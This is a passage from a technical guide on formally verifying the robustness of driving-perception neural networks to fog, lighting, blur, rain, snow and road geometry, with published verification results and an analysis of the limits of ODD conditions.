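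These limits tie two inputs to each other, which VNN-LIB, the usual file format for queries, could not express until version 2.0 was released in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the yearly contest in which verifiers run on shared problems, and list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not handle. Before version 2.0, some contributors built the missing mathematics into the network itself, as the fog layer does.

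Most road scenes contain objects at many depths, so no single change of variable makes every pixel linear. The verifier can instead enclose each pixel's curve in a band between two parallel straight lines in β, one joining the curve's endpoints and the other tangent to it. For the dark car at 50 m, the band is 0.047 wide, or 12 of the usual 256 brightness steps. Cutting the fog range into four equal pieces reduces the widest band to 0.004, about one step. For an equally dark object at 150 m, the width is 0.19 before the cut and at most 0.03 after it, so distant objects determine how finely the engineer has to cut. The resulting region is a thin over-approximation, because each pixel may lie anywhere in its own band. Some verifiers can also bound the exponential directly, as they already do for the exponentials in a vision transformer's softmax step.

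### DeepCert and the speed signs

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran the single-distance version of this query on networks that read speed signs. Their haze formula is (1 − ε)c + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε, between 0 and 1, represents its density. The formula has no depth term, so ε corresponds to 1 − e^(−βd) at one fixed distance.

They passed the problem to a verifier called Marabou as four groups of constraints:

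- The scores Y are the network's output for the image X.
- The haze level ε lies between 0 and a maximum p.
- Every pixel of X follows the haze formula.
- Some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

If Marabou proves that no values satisfy all the constraints, the network classifies the image correctly at every haze level up to p. If it finds a solution, that solution is a hazy image that the network misclassifies. A binary search over p then finds the lowest haze level at which an error occurs.

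The images came from a German traffic sign collection and measured 32 by 32 pixels. Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to distinguish seven speed limits, with accuracies from 82% to 99%. They applied formal verification only to the two smallest networks, 1A and 1B, on 30 images of one speed limit that the networks classified correctly. For comparison, they also computed the smallest norm ball that contained an error. Three of the published results are shown here, with the haze level converted into visibility:

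| Image | Network | Smallest norm ball with an error | Lowest haze level with an error | Visibility if the sign were 50 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.623 | 154 m |
| 4 | 1B | 0.006 | 0.525 | 201 m |
| 114 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.451 | 250 m |
| 114 | 1B | 0.002 | 0.225 | 588 m |
| 47 | 1A | 0.006 | 0.592 | 167 m |
| 47 | 1B | 0.006 | 0.752 | 107 m |

On image 4, network 1B has the larger norm ball, but 1A withstands more haze. On the other two images, the networks' norm balls are equal, but their haze levels differ widely. Paterson and colleagues conclude that norm-ball robustness is a poor guide to performance in haze. The evidence from image 4 is weaker than it looks, because the published norm-ball values are all 0.002, 0.006 or 0.010. These appear to be steps of the binary search, which would make 0.002 and 0.006 neighbouring results. The difference in haze on image 4 is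 real, since the two levels are about 25 such steps apart, but the norm balls differ by only the smallest amount the search could detect.

The last column is only an illustration, since the formula includes no distance. At 50 m, the sample ODD requires correct answers up to ε = 0.632, so both networks fail on image 4, though 1A fails by only 4 m of visibility. If the sign were 25 m away, the same haze levels would correspond to visibilities of 77 m and 101 m, and both networks would pass. We can't tell which result applies without knowing the distance.

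Paterson and colleagues also searched for errors by ordinary testing, which tries one haze level at a time. For all 30 traffic signs, testing and verification gave the same threshold. The two methods differed in a second study on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One network classified a lorry as a car at ε = 0.0723, correctly as a lorry at 0.18 and 0.2, and as a bird at 0.365. The tests missed the first error and reported 0.365 as the threshold. Verification found the first error because a proof has to cover every level between the tested ones.

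A finer series of tests would have found it too. With one parameter and 256 brightness steps, the number of possible images is finite. Each pixel value moves in one direction as ε grows, so it can change at most 255 times. A sign of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours has 3,072 values, so haze can produce at most about 783,000 different images of it. A computer can run a small network on all of them, which amounts to a proof and treats the rounding of pixel values exactly. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses this kind of enumeration for filters such as averaging, whose window sizes are whole numbers. The method becomes impractical for camera images with a million pixels, or when the airlight also varies.

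### Contrast, blur and noise

Paterson and colleagues tested, but did not verify, how their networks handle changes in contrast and blur. Their contrast formula, (c − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) clipped to between 0 and 1, isn't linear in ε. Substituting u = 1/(1 − ε) turns the unclipped formula into 0.5 + u(c − 0.5), which is linear in u, and ReLU units can do the clipping. Contrast therefore has an exact encoding, as haze does at a single distance. The general method of placing an image change in front of the network predates DeepCert. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) uses such layers to let verifiers built for norm balls handle meaningful changes to an image.

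Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a small table of weights called the kernel. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) makes the kernel depend on a single number z. For a short diagonal camera shake, the pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each. At z = 0 the image is sharp, and at z = 1 all three pixels have equal weight. For a given photograph, the blurred image is linear in z, so it can be encoded in the same kind of extra layer as haze.

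They tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 CIFAR-10 images. For a blur that averages over 3 by 3 pixels, at up to a fifth of full strength, the verifier proved 46 images safe and found errors on the other 4. At full strength, it proved 32 safe, and with a 9 by 9 window only 10. No query timed out. An older method, which bounds each pixel independently, proved none of the 50 safe even for the smallest window. That method covers a much larger family of blurs, so its failure doesn't mean the network is weak against ordinary blur, but it does show how many proofs can be lost when the input region no longer links the pixels' values.

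The parameter z has no physical unit. At z = 0.5, the image is an even mixture of the sharp and blurred pictures, which differs from the blur produced by a camera shake of half the length. An ODD that limited vibration in millimetres would need another model to connect that limit to z. For fog, the formula for β already provides this connection.

A proof along a single parameter covers only a thin curve in the space of all images, and a photograph taken in real fog will almost never lie exactly on that curve, because of electronic noise and rounding. The region therefore has to include nearby images, for instance by letting every pixel vary by ±δ. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an allowance can reduce the number of cases proved safe. With a horizontal motion blur controlled by one parameter, the verifier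 proved 169 of 300 cases safe. When each weight on the blur line could vary separately, the number fell to 135. When every pixel could also change by up to 0.04, about 10 brightness steps, the verifier proved only 50 cases safe and found errors in 206.

The allowance of 0.04 is generous for daylight, and a proof has to cover the worst pattern of noise, which a camera would rarely produce. Even so, results for blur alone and noise alone do not predict the result for both together. Results for the speed-sign networks would also get worse. On image 4, a worst-case change of one brightness step per pixel is enough to make network 1A err, even without haze.

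When a sensor's behaviour has no convenient formula, engineers can train a small network to imitate it. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial wildfire detector whose sensor manufacturer supplied a nonlinear blur function that verifiers cannot easily process. The researchers trained a network to reproduce this function from four parameters (two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target), placed it in front of the detector and verified the two together. According to the paper, the imitation's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. A strict proof about the original function would also need an upper bound on this error over the whole parameter range, with the region enlarged by that bound.

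Fog itself has received little attention since 2021. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 contest concerns fog or haze, and most of the image benchmarks still use norm balls. One image benchmark, MetaRoom, starts with a camera moving along a single axis but then replaces the movement with separate bounds on each pixel, which discards the link between the pixels. The research on blur suggests that current verifiers could handle fog on fairly large networks with small images, although each query would still cover only one base scene.

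### Where the fog formula can fail

A proof with the fog formula applies to a real camera only if several assumptions hold. The first is that the depth is accurate. An ordinary photograph does not record depth, so the engineer has to take it from a laser scanner or a 3D model. If the dark car is 55 m away instead of 50 m, its pixel at the fog limit is 0.60 instead of 0.58, an error of about five brightness steps. Applying the single-distance formula to a whole road scene causes larger errors. At ε = 0.63, it replaces 63% of the light from the bonnet of the camera's own car, 2 m away, with airlight, whereas fog at the ODD's limit would replace only about 4%. The result looks like a dirty windscreen, and a network that works on such images may still fail in real fog, which hides distant objects first.

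Fog is often patchy. If a bank begins 40 m ahead, the nearby road looks clear while a car beyond that point has almost disappeared, and no single β produces both. In a recorded image, objects would fade faster with distance than a constant β allows. Shallow ground fog has a similar effect, hiding a car's wheels but not its roof. A visibility sensor on the vehicle may miss the bank because it measures only the surrounding air. The engineer can let β differ between sections of the road, which adds one variable per section.

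The airlight A changes with the time of day and the cloud above the fog. If A can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the dark car's pixel at the fog limit can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.64. A proof that fixes A at 0.8 doesn't cover a gloomy morning, when the whole image would be darker. Fog is also brighter in the direction of the sun, so A can vary across a single image. Sunlight, rain and snow each need a separate model.

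MOR describes visible light. BSI notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible wavelengths, and that obscuration also depends on the size and composition of the particles. Fog droplets are large enough to affect all colours almost equally, but fine haze and smoke scatter blue light more than red. A formula with one β for all three colour channels would not reproduce the colour shift from haze or smoke. For an infrared camera, the ODD's 150 m may correspond to a quite different β.

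The formula also treats light scattered out of a beam as lost, but some of it reaches the camera from a slightly different direction and forms a halo round every lamp. At 50 m, the formula dims a rear lamp but leaves its outline sharp, whereas a real camera may record a broad glow in which two lamps merge. A network that judges distance by the size or spacing of lamps could make errors that the proof doesn't cover. A blur layer whose width grows with βd would be a better model but would be harder to verify.

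Finally, the formula describes amounts of light, but most cameras store values that have passed through a brightness curve, which typically raises the light to the power 1/2.2. If 0.2 and 0.8 are stored values, they must be converted to amounts of light before mixing, and the result converted back. This gives 0.66 at the fog limit instead of 0.58, a difference of 20 brightness steps. Automatic exposure adds another error, because the camera darkens the whole image when bright fog fills the view. Both effects would make computed and recorded images differ in overall brightness, even where the depth is correct.

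An engineer can estimate the combined error by photographing one scene in clear air and again in fog of measured density, then comparing the second photograph with the computed image. The largest difference suggests the allowance δ that the region needs, although other scenes may differ more. Current verifiers can tolerate only a small allowance. Ladner and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 networks trained to make proofs easier, a leading verifier proved correct answers for 66% of the test images with an allowance of 2 brightness steps, but for only 35% with 8. An uncorrected brightness curve alone would require an allowance of 20 steps.

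## Handling light, rain and snow

Fog translates into pixel values because a single number, β, determines how it changes every pixel. Illuminance in lux and rainfall in millimetres per hour are equally precise measures, but they don't determine an image, because the camera compensates for most changes in light and the same amount of rain can fall as a few large drops or many small ones.

### Light levels and automatic exposure

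BSI's 2020 taxonomy defines day as ambient light above 2,000 lux and night as light below 1 lux. Everything between counts as low ambient light, so that class spans a factor of 2,000. For daytime, the taxonomy also includes the sun's elevation, its position (in front, behind, left or right) and the cloud cover, which an ODD may give in oktas, or eighths of the sky. The sample ODD uses only the elevation, from 10° to 60°. This angle can be calculated from the time and location, but it doesn't show how much light reaches the road, which may be under a thundercloud or in a tunnel.

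Even a figure in lux would barely constrain pixel values. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025), a method for designing cameras together with the networks that use them, models a pixel as the product of exposure time, gain (electronic amplification) and incoming light. Automatic exposure adjusts the first two to keep the product roughly constant. If the light falls from 20,000 lux, a bright day, to 200 lux, the camera can keep the average pixel value the same by lengthening its exposure from 5 to 20 milliseconds and raising its gain 25 times.

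Noise and blur do increase. In the same model, noise from the random arrival of photons becomes 5 times as strong, and the sensor's thermal noise becomes 25 times as strong. At 70 km/h, the car moves 39 cm during the exposure instead of 10 cm, which blurs nearby objects. A limit in lux is therefore mainly a limit on noise and blur, and translating it requires the camera's exposure settings at each light level.

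Those settings also depend on earlier images. The control network of Yan and colleagues uses each image to choose the exposure for the next, so a car leaving a tunnel records at least one image with an exposure suited to the dark. Exposure also depends on what is in the scene. In *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), which concerns cameras inside cars, automatic exposure aimed for a mid-grey average and overexposed a face because the dark roof and rear seats filled most of the picture. A black lorry ahead could have the same effect on the road beside it. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) explains that conventional methods choose one exposure for the whole image, so they cannot correct sunlit and shaded areas separately.

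Many cameras then apply tone mapping, which brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones. If the mapping differs between parts of the image, two patches that send the same light to the camera can have different pixel values.

### What a brightness constraint proves

The simplest lighting constraint, which adds the same variable amount to every pixel, is a poor model of dusk. If asphalt has a value of 0.2 and a lane marking has a value of 0.8, both proportional to the light, then halving the light gives 0.1 and 0.4, and the marking is still four times as bright. Subtracting 0.15 from both original values gives 0.05 and 0.65, which makes the marking 13 times as bright. Dusk also removes shadows and makes lamps more prominent. A rear lamp that adds 0.02 to its pixel by day would add 2.0 after a hundredfold increase in exposure and gain, saturating the pixel at 1.

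Multiplying every pixel by a factor k is a better model, because a change in exposure does the same thing:

x = min(1, k·c).

As before, c is the pixel's value in the base scene. The product is linear in k and ReLU units can do the clipping, so the encoding is exact. If k runs from 0.5 to 2, a successful proof shows that the network's output is correct for this scene at any exposure from half to twice the original. For a camera that stores light raised to the power 1/2.2, the same exposures correspond to k between 0.73 and 1.37. The base photograph should contain no saturated pixels, because darkening them does not restore the lost detail.

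A contrast constraint can also have a physical meaning. When low sun hits a dusty windscreen, stray light spreads a roughly even veil over the image, which the single-distance haze formula describes well. A proof that covers a range of veil strengths does not cover the bright flare around the sun, and neither this constraint nor the previous one supports a claim about light levels in lux.

### Shadows and glare

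A lorry 4 m high casts a shadow 23 m long when the sun is at 10°, and 2.3 m long at 60°. If the sun is at right angles to the road, the longer shadow crosses six 3.7 m lanes. The shadow's direction depends on the sun's position relative to the road, which the sample ODD does not limit. Such a limit would be hard to respect. On a curve with a radius of 500 m, a car turns through 90° in 785 m, or about 40 seconds at 70 km/h, so a sun that was straight ahead ends up at the car's side.

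Shadows are difficult for a verifier to handle because a patch of road changes abruptly from dark to bright when the edge of a shadow passes over it as the sun rises. If the engineer gives each pixel its own range from shaded to sunlit, the input region includes every pattern of light and dark on the road, including a dark patch shaped like a car. The verifier would then be unlikely to prove that the network does not brake on an empty road.

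Glare depends on geometry as well. The sample ODD's lower limit of 10° on the sun's elevation keeps the sun out of the picture only if the camera's view ends below that angle. When the sun is at 10° and the road is wet, its reflection can also appear about 7 m ahead of a camera mounted 1.3 m above the ground. A program can compute glare from a 3D model of the scene, one image at a time, but no short formula gives it for all elevations. One alternative is a learned generator that takes the sun's elevation as an input.

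### What a rain rate leaves open

BSI warns that the effect of rain on a vehicle's systems may depend on how the water is distributed over drop sizes. The reason is simple geometry. Let each cubic metre of air contain N drops of diameter D, falling at speed V. They deliver water at a rate of R = N·(πD³/6)·V. The extinction coefficient is β = N·πD²/2, twice the drops' total cross-section, because diffraction removes as much light from the beam as direct blocking does. Dividing one by the other gives

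β = 3R/(D·V).

Small drops also fall more slowly, so they block far more light for the same rain rate.

Sumi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors*, tested this in a large Japanese rain simulator. They calculated the MOR from drop counts made with a laser instrument. For comparison, the last column of the table uses a standard formula from Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. In this formula, the share of light that survives d kilometres of rain is e^(−0.312·R^0.67·d), with R in mm/h.

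| Rain rate set | Drops | MOR from counted drops | MOR from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mm/h | mostly 1 mm or less | 67 m | 750 m |
| 80 mm/h | few small drops | 190 m | 510 m |
| 200 mm/h | many small drops, many of 1 to 3 mm | 44 m | 280 m |
| 300 mm/h | many of 2 to 5 mm | 104 m | 210 m |

In the simulator, 45 mm/h of small drops reduced visibility more than 300 mm/h of large ones, whereas in the formula visibility always falls as the rain rate rises. The 45 mm/h rain also stopped all four depth cameras in the experiment from detecting a wet black plate a few metres away, while the 300 mm/h rain affected them much less. The nozzles produced deliberately unusual mixtures of drops, so the table does not refute the formula for ordinary rain, but it shows that a rain rate alone sets no reliable limit on visibility.

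Sumi and colleagues also calculated the rainfall rates at which drops of a single size would reduce the MOR to 67 m. The rates are 35 mm/h for 0.4 mm drops, 216 mm/h for 1 mm drops and 1,308 mm/h for 3 mm drops. For a given drop size, extinction is proportional to the rainfall rate, so these figures can be scaled to the sample ODD's limit of 2.5 mm/h. At that rate, visibility is 0.9 km with 0.4 mm drops, 5.8 km with 1 mm drops and 35 km with 3 mm drops. The formula, which assumes a typical mixture of drop sizes, gives 5.2 km.

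All these values are well above the fog limit of 150 m. In the worst case, with 0.4 mm drops, the dark car at 50 m brightens from 0.20 to 0.29, compared with 0.58 in the densest permitted fog. The layer placed in front of the network to model fog can therefore also model this effect of rain, with a small range of β.

### Streaks, wet glass and wet roads

Most drops are too small or too far away to be visible individually. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that in rain of 5 mm/h only 0.7% of the drops cover a pixel or more, and the rest merge into haze. The nearest drops appear as streaks, whose length is the drop's speed multiplied by the exposure time. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a program that adds rain to 3D driving scenes, uses formulas for drop speed fitted to measured data. With these formulas, a 2 mm drop leaves a streak 2.9 cm long that hides 7% of the background in a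 5-millisecond exposure. At 50 milliseconds, the streak is ten times as long and a tenth as opaque. Because cameras use longer exposures in poor light, the same rain looks different then than it does at noon.

An exact description of the rain streaks would need far too many variables. At a rainfall rate of 1.2 mm/h, Wang and colleagues count 271 drops per cubic metre, or about 58,500 in the 216 cubic metres where they draw streaks. Describing each drop by three coordinates and a diameter would take about 234,000 numbers. These numbers still would not determine a streak's brightness, because a drop gathers light over an angle of 165°, much of it from outside the camera's view.

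The engineer can instead let each pixel vary by a small allowance. A sky-coloured streak of brightness 0.9 over the dark car changes the pixel by about 12 brightness steps at the short exposure, but only one at the long exposure. The effects of overlapping streaks add up. Current verifiers usually can't handle an allowance of 12 steps, but they may be able to handle one or two.

Three other effects have no useful formula in terms of the rain rate:

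- Drops on the windscreen act as small lenses. A 2 mm drop 5 cm in front of the camera covers about the same angle as a car 50 m away, though it is out of focus. The number of drops depends on the car's speed, the wipers and the time since their last stroke. A car's own rain sensor also responds to wet glass. The usual type, as *A Review of Detection and Removal of Raindrops in Automotive Vision Systems* describes it, measures infrared light reflected from a small area of the windscreen.
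- A wet road darkens and reflects lamps, vehicles and sky. The depth of the water depends on the road as well as the rain. In a formula that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Permitted speed decision of single-unit trucks with emergency braking maneuver*, use to calculate tyre grip, doubling the distance over which water drains deepens it by a third, exactly as much as doubling the rain rate.
- Spray comes from the wheels of other vehicles. It depends on their speed, size and distance, and it often hides the very vehicle for which the network should brake.

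Roads also stay wet after rain stops, so the sample ODD with R = 0 and speeds up to 70 km/h includes reflections and spray. A proof that uses only dry base scenes does not cover that ODD.

### Measured effects on detection

Camera experiments mostly use rain rates much higher than 2.5 mm/h. Roh, Kim and Im (2020), in *Analysis of Impact of Rain Conditions on ADAS*, drove a car with a commercial lane-detection camera through artificial rain of 10, 20 and 30 mm/h. Up to 20 mm/h, the camera still recognised lane markings more than 40 m ahead on average, even at 60 km/h. At 30 mm/h, the range fell to zero at 48 and 60 km/h, but dropped by only about 10 m at 30 km/h. The abstract reports failure above 20 mm/h at every speed, which does not match the 30 km/h result. The detailed measurements suggest that rain and speed act together, which supports the sample ODD's lower speed limit in rain.

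The truck study by Yan and colleagues covers rain rates close to the sample limit, but with a human observer. On real roads, people could see a black cube with 10 cm sides from more than 210 m away when the rain was below 3.5 mm/h, but only from shorter distances when it was heavier. The evidence consists of 70 readings, and a person looking past moving wipers may cope better than a network that receives single images.

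Public datasets have the same gap. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes recordings in rain of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h, with drop sizes, wind and visibility. The images in *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) show a car and a dummy pedestrian at 4 to 250 m, but the rain is always 64 mm/h. A network that performs well on these recordings has been tested in heavier rain than the sample ODD permits, but not necessarily in the fine drizzle or low sun that can accompany light rain.

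The stated rates can be wrong as well. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite calibration measurements at a German test site where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In their own measurements, rain was uneven within an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. They therefore recommend describing each test path by an equivalent natural rain rate, its uncertainty and a score for how closely the drops resemble real rain.

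### Snowfall

For snow, BSI's 2020 taxonomy avoids a rate altogether. It classifies snowfall by the visibility that a person judges, provided that snow alone reduces it:

- light snow: more than 1 km
- moderate snow: 0.5 to 1 km
- heavy snow: less than 0.5 km

BSI explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure and that the build-up of snow on surfaces may matter more than the rate.

The boundary therefore depends on an observer, who must separate the effect of snow from that of mist and decide when a distant object has disappeared. Visibility calculations usually assume that people lose sight of an object when its contrast falls to 2%, according to Sumi and colleagues, whereas MOR uses 5%. If an observer with the 2% threshold reports 1 km, the MOR is about 770 m. The boundary of light snow is then at a β of 0.0039 per metre instead of 0.0030. A careful engineer would use the larger value,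 which is still well inside the range for fog.

Loss of light is the easy part of handling snow, as it is with rain. The harder parts are flakes near the camera, which hide parts of the scene, and lying snow, which covers lane markings. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program that generates driving videos, calculates snow depth by multiplying the snowfall rate (as water) by the duration and by the ratio of water density to snow density. Fresh snow has about a tenth of the density of water, so snowfall of 1 mm/h produces about 1 cm of snow in an hour and 3 cm in three hours. The visibility class can stay the same throughout while the road in the image turns from grey to white. An ODD that permits snow therefore needs a separate limit on snow cover. The sample ODD does not list snow, so a restrictive reading excludes it and avoids the problem.

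### Generated weather images

Image generators can now produce the effects that formulas miss. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a video model on real recordings of bad weather so that it can turn a sunny drive into a wet or snowy one, with tyre spray, moving wipers and reflections. The training penalises changes to lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians, because a test is meaningless if the generator removes the car ahead. Less specialised tools can make unwanted changes. When Wang and colleagues asked a general image model to change only the weather, it also added an umbrella above a pedestrian in one of three camera views.

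RealWeather takes its weather from a text prompt, without a rate in mm/h. *GSRAIN* comes closest to the units of an ODD. It sets the number, size and speed of the drops from measured rain between 0 and 13 mm/h, a range that includes the sample limit. However, a separate model makes the scene look wet, and Wang and colleagues trained it without rain rates, on 80% of a set of 161 clear and 161 rainy images. In muSync-GS, a rate in mm/h determines the water film, the tyre grip and the appearance of the road. Chen and colleagues checked the vehicle's resulting motion against a driving simulator, but this check does not validate the look of the rain.

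The labels for light are even coarser. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) turns daytime images into night images to fill gaps in test sets. It uses only two labels, day and night, and reports that finer labels such as dusk reduce labelling accuracy. Written prompts worked poorly, so the generator was trained on real day and night images from the same dataset. None of these generators accepts a light level in lux as an input.

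Tests with generated images can still reveal faults. Wang and colleagues tested a driving network in a scene where another car cuts in. The network collided in rain of 8.5 and 12 mm/h, but not at 1.2 mm/h or in clear weather. In a second scene, with a stationary car 40 m ahead, it avoided a collision at every rainfall rate. The smallest time to collision was 0.25 s in clear weather, 0.18 s at 8.5 mm/h and 0.25 s again at 12 mm/h. Wang and colleagues report one run per condition, so such differences may have little to do with the rain.

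Generated images, like simulator images, cannot support a proof because a collection of images is not an input region. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness over every input and every permitted change of features such as weather or vehicle colour, but tests only a finite number of generated variants. The tests showed that recolouring the car ahead could make a network violate a rule against accelerating towards it.

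If a network passes a test on 1,000 independently generated images of rain without an error, its error rate on images from that generator is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This figure applies to real rain only if the generator produces the same variety of images as real rain does. Verifying the generator and the network as a single model would in principle cover every image the generator can produce, but today's video generators are far too large for verifiers.

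### A decision for the rain and sun lines

In the sample ODD, rain's effect on visibility should move from the rain line to the fog line, which should require an MOR of at least 150 m whatever the cause. A fog proof with β from 0 to 0.02 then also covers haze from rain. The new wording also excludes short cloudbursts that the one-minute average would allow. With 1 mm drops, for example, a one-second burst at 150 mm/h cuts visibility to 96 m. If the two limits stayed separate, fog at 150 m combined with 2.5 mm/h of fine drops could reduce visibility to 129 m, and the proof would need β up to 0.0232.

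The 2.5 mm/h limit remains a condition for driving but does not define an input region. A new line for the road surface should permit wet roads at any rain rate, including zero, and exclude standing water. A pixel allowance can cover faint streaks, but evidence on strong streaks, drops on the glass, reflections and spray has to come from tests, preferably in natural rain near the limit with recorded drop sizes.

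The sun line also remains a condition on the vehicle, which can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and its position. For the proof, engineers should choose base scenes with the sun at 10°, 35° and 60°, in each of BSI's four positions, under clear, partly cloudy and overcast skies. That makes 36 scenes for one stretch of road, each with its own query for exposures from half to twice the normal level. The formal claim covers those 36 scenes, and testing provides the evidence for every sun position between them.

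## Computing every image of a known road scene

Fog and light change how bright an object looks, while curve radius, gradient, lane width and the camera's position change which object a pixel shows. The formulas for these geometric effects are short and exact, but a small change in geometry can switch a pixel from dark grass to white paint. Such jumps are harder for verifiers to handle than the smooth changes in brightness that fog causes.

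### From curve radius to pixels

For a camera 1.3 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1 m wide and 50 m away covers 1,000/50 = 20 pixels. On a bend of radius R, the centre of the lane d metres ahead is about d²/(2R) metres to the side of straight ahead. For R = 500 m and d = 50 m, this is 2.5 m, or 50 pixels. The sample ODD permits bends in both directions, so the lane centre can be up to 50 pixels to the left or right.

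In terms of curvature, the shift is 500κd pixels. This is linear in κ, which is another reason to prefer curvature to radius. At the limit of κ = 0.002, the shift is one pixel per metre of distance.

The pixel values vary much less simply. Suppose the road is a single lane 3.7 m wide, with asphalt of brightness 0.4, white edge lines of 0.9 and grass of 0.2 on both sides. In the image row that shows the road 50 m ahead, the lane is 74 pixels wide. On a straight road, the middle pixel of that row shows asphalt. On a curve of radius 700 m it shows an edge line, and at 500 m it shows grass, because the lane has moved by more than half its width. About 170 pixels in the row can show any of the three, so the value of each pixel ranges from 0.2 to 0.9.

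Like the box for shadows, a box built from these ranges is useless because, even for an empty road, it contains images with a dark patch shaped like a car. The dark car in the fog example has a brightness of 0.2, the same as the grass. If it stands 50 m ahead, it hides ground at least 50 m away, where every pixel can be as dark as grass on some permitted bend.

Cutting the curvature range into pieces helps, but slowly. To fix the lane's position to within one pixel at 50 m, the engineer needs 100 pieces, and at 150 m, 300 pieces. For fog, four pieces were enough to narrow the band for the car at 50 m to about one brightness step. Other geometric quantities also move the lane in the image:

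| Change | Shift at 10 m | Shift at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Bend with a radius of 500 m | 10 pixels sideways | 50 pixels sideways |
| Lane 5 m wide instead of 3.7 m | 65 pixels at each edge | 13 pixels at each edge |
| Car 0.5 m from the lane centre | 50 pixels sideways | 10 pixels sideways |
| Camera turned sideways by 1° | 17 pixels sideways | 17 pixels sideways |
| Camera tilted down by 1°, as in braking | 17 pixels upwards | 17 pixels upwards |
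| 4% upward slope starting 20 m ahead | none | 24 pixels upwards |

The sample ODD limits only the first two. The engineer has to choose ranges for the car's position in the lane and the camera's angle, and state them in the claim.

ISO divides gradient into up-slopes, down-slopes and level road, but the image of the lane depends on how the gradient changes. On a steady slope the car tilts with the road, so the lane ahead looks the same as on level ground. An ODD that permits gradients up to 4% in either direction also permits an abrupt crest 20 m ahead where 4% up becomes 4% down, and this crest would hide the road surface 50 m away. A limit on how quickly the gradient changes would constrain the image better.

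### Verified rotation and translation

Researchers first studied how pixels move when a program rotates, shifts, stretches or shears a photograph. To find a pixel's value in a rotated photograph, the program rotates the pixel's position back by the same angle and takes a weighted average of the four original pixels around that point. As the angle grows, the point passes over light and dark areas, so the value rises and falls irregularly.

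DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines that depend on the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

1. It computes the rotated image at a number of sample angles and fits the closest line that stays below all the samples.
2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change.
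3. It lowers the line far enough to cover any dip between samples. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart, the curve can dip at most 0.01 below the line.

The upper line works the same way. All the lines depend on the same angle, so the region keeps much of the information about how pixel values vary together, which a box discards.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes the early programs as exceedingly slow and notes that most newer work had turned to methods whose guarantees hold only with a certain probability. Super-DeepG, a program by Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor evaluates for all pixels at once. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° in either direction, Super-DeepG proved 98 of 100 images safe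 and took 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG proved the same number but took 211 seconds per image, partly because it ran on an ordinary processor. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10°, both programs proved 65 of 100 safe, out of 74 that the network classified correctly without rotation. On the harder TinyImageNet collection, Super-DeepG proved 18 of 100 safe for rotations of up to 5°.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) makes the region around each curve tighter by replacing the single lines with bent ones made of several segments. With the digit rotations split into 6° pieces, this method proved 91 images safe and Super-DeepG proved 86. But when Cohen and colleagues split the range into 1° pieces, Super-DeepG proved 98 safe and still took far less time (0.40 seconds per image instead of 28). With a single parameter, using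 smaller pieces worked better than using tighter bounds on larger ones.

For a road camera, these transformations reproduce only some of the effects of camera movement. Rotating the photograph reproduces the effect of the camera rolling around its line of sight. Shifting it approximates a small turn, although a turn of 1° moves the middle of the image by 17 pixels and a point 500 pixels from the middle by 22. Shifting the photograph cannot reproduce a sideways movement of the camera, because near objects then move further in the image than distant ones and uncover what was behind them.

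A bend moves each row of the image by a different amount. On a flat road, a short formula gives this amount, and DeepG's three steps should work with it. But trees, signs and cars rise above the road surface, so the program would also need their distances.

### Rendering with a range of camera positions

A 3D model of the scene supplies these distances and the hidden surfaces. One widely used kind consists of Gaussians, soft-edged coloured blobs that each have a position, shape, colour and opacity. A program adjusts hundreds of thousands of them until they reproduce a set of photographs, and can then draw ("splat") the scene from new viewpoints. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, calculate bounds on all the images that such a scene can produce while the camera moves through a range of positions and angles. The ordinary procedure for drawing one pixel has four steps:

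1. **Projection.** The program works out where each Gaussian lies relative to the camera and divides by its depth to find its place in the image, where the blob becomes an ellipse.
2. **Opacity.** It calculates how strongly each ellipse covers the pixel. The opacity is highest at the centre of the ellipse and falls towards the edge, at a rate that depends on the inverse of a matrix describing the ellipse's shape.
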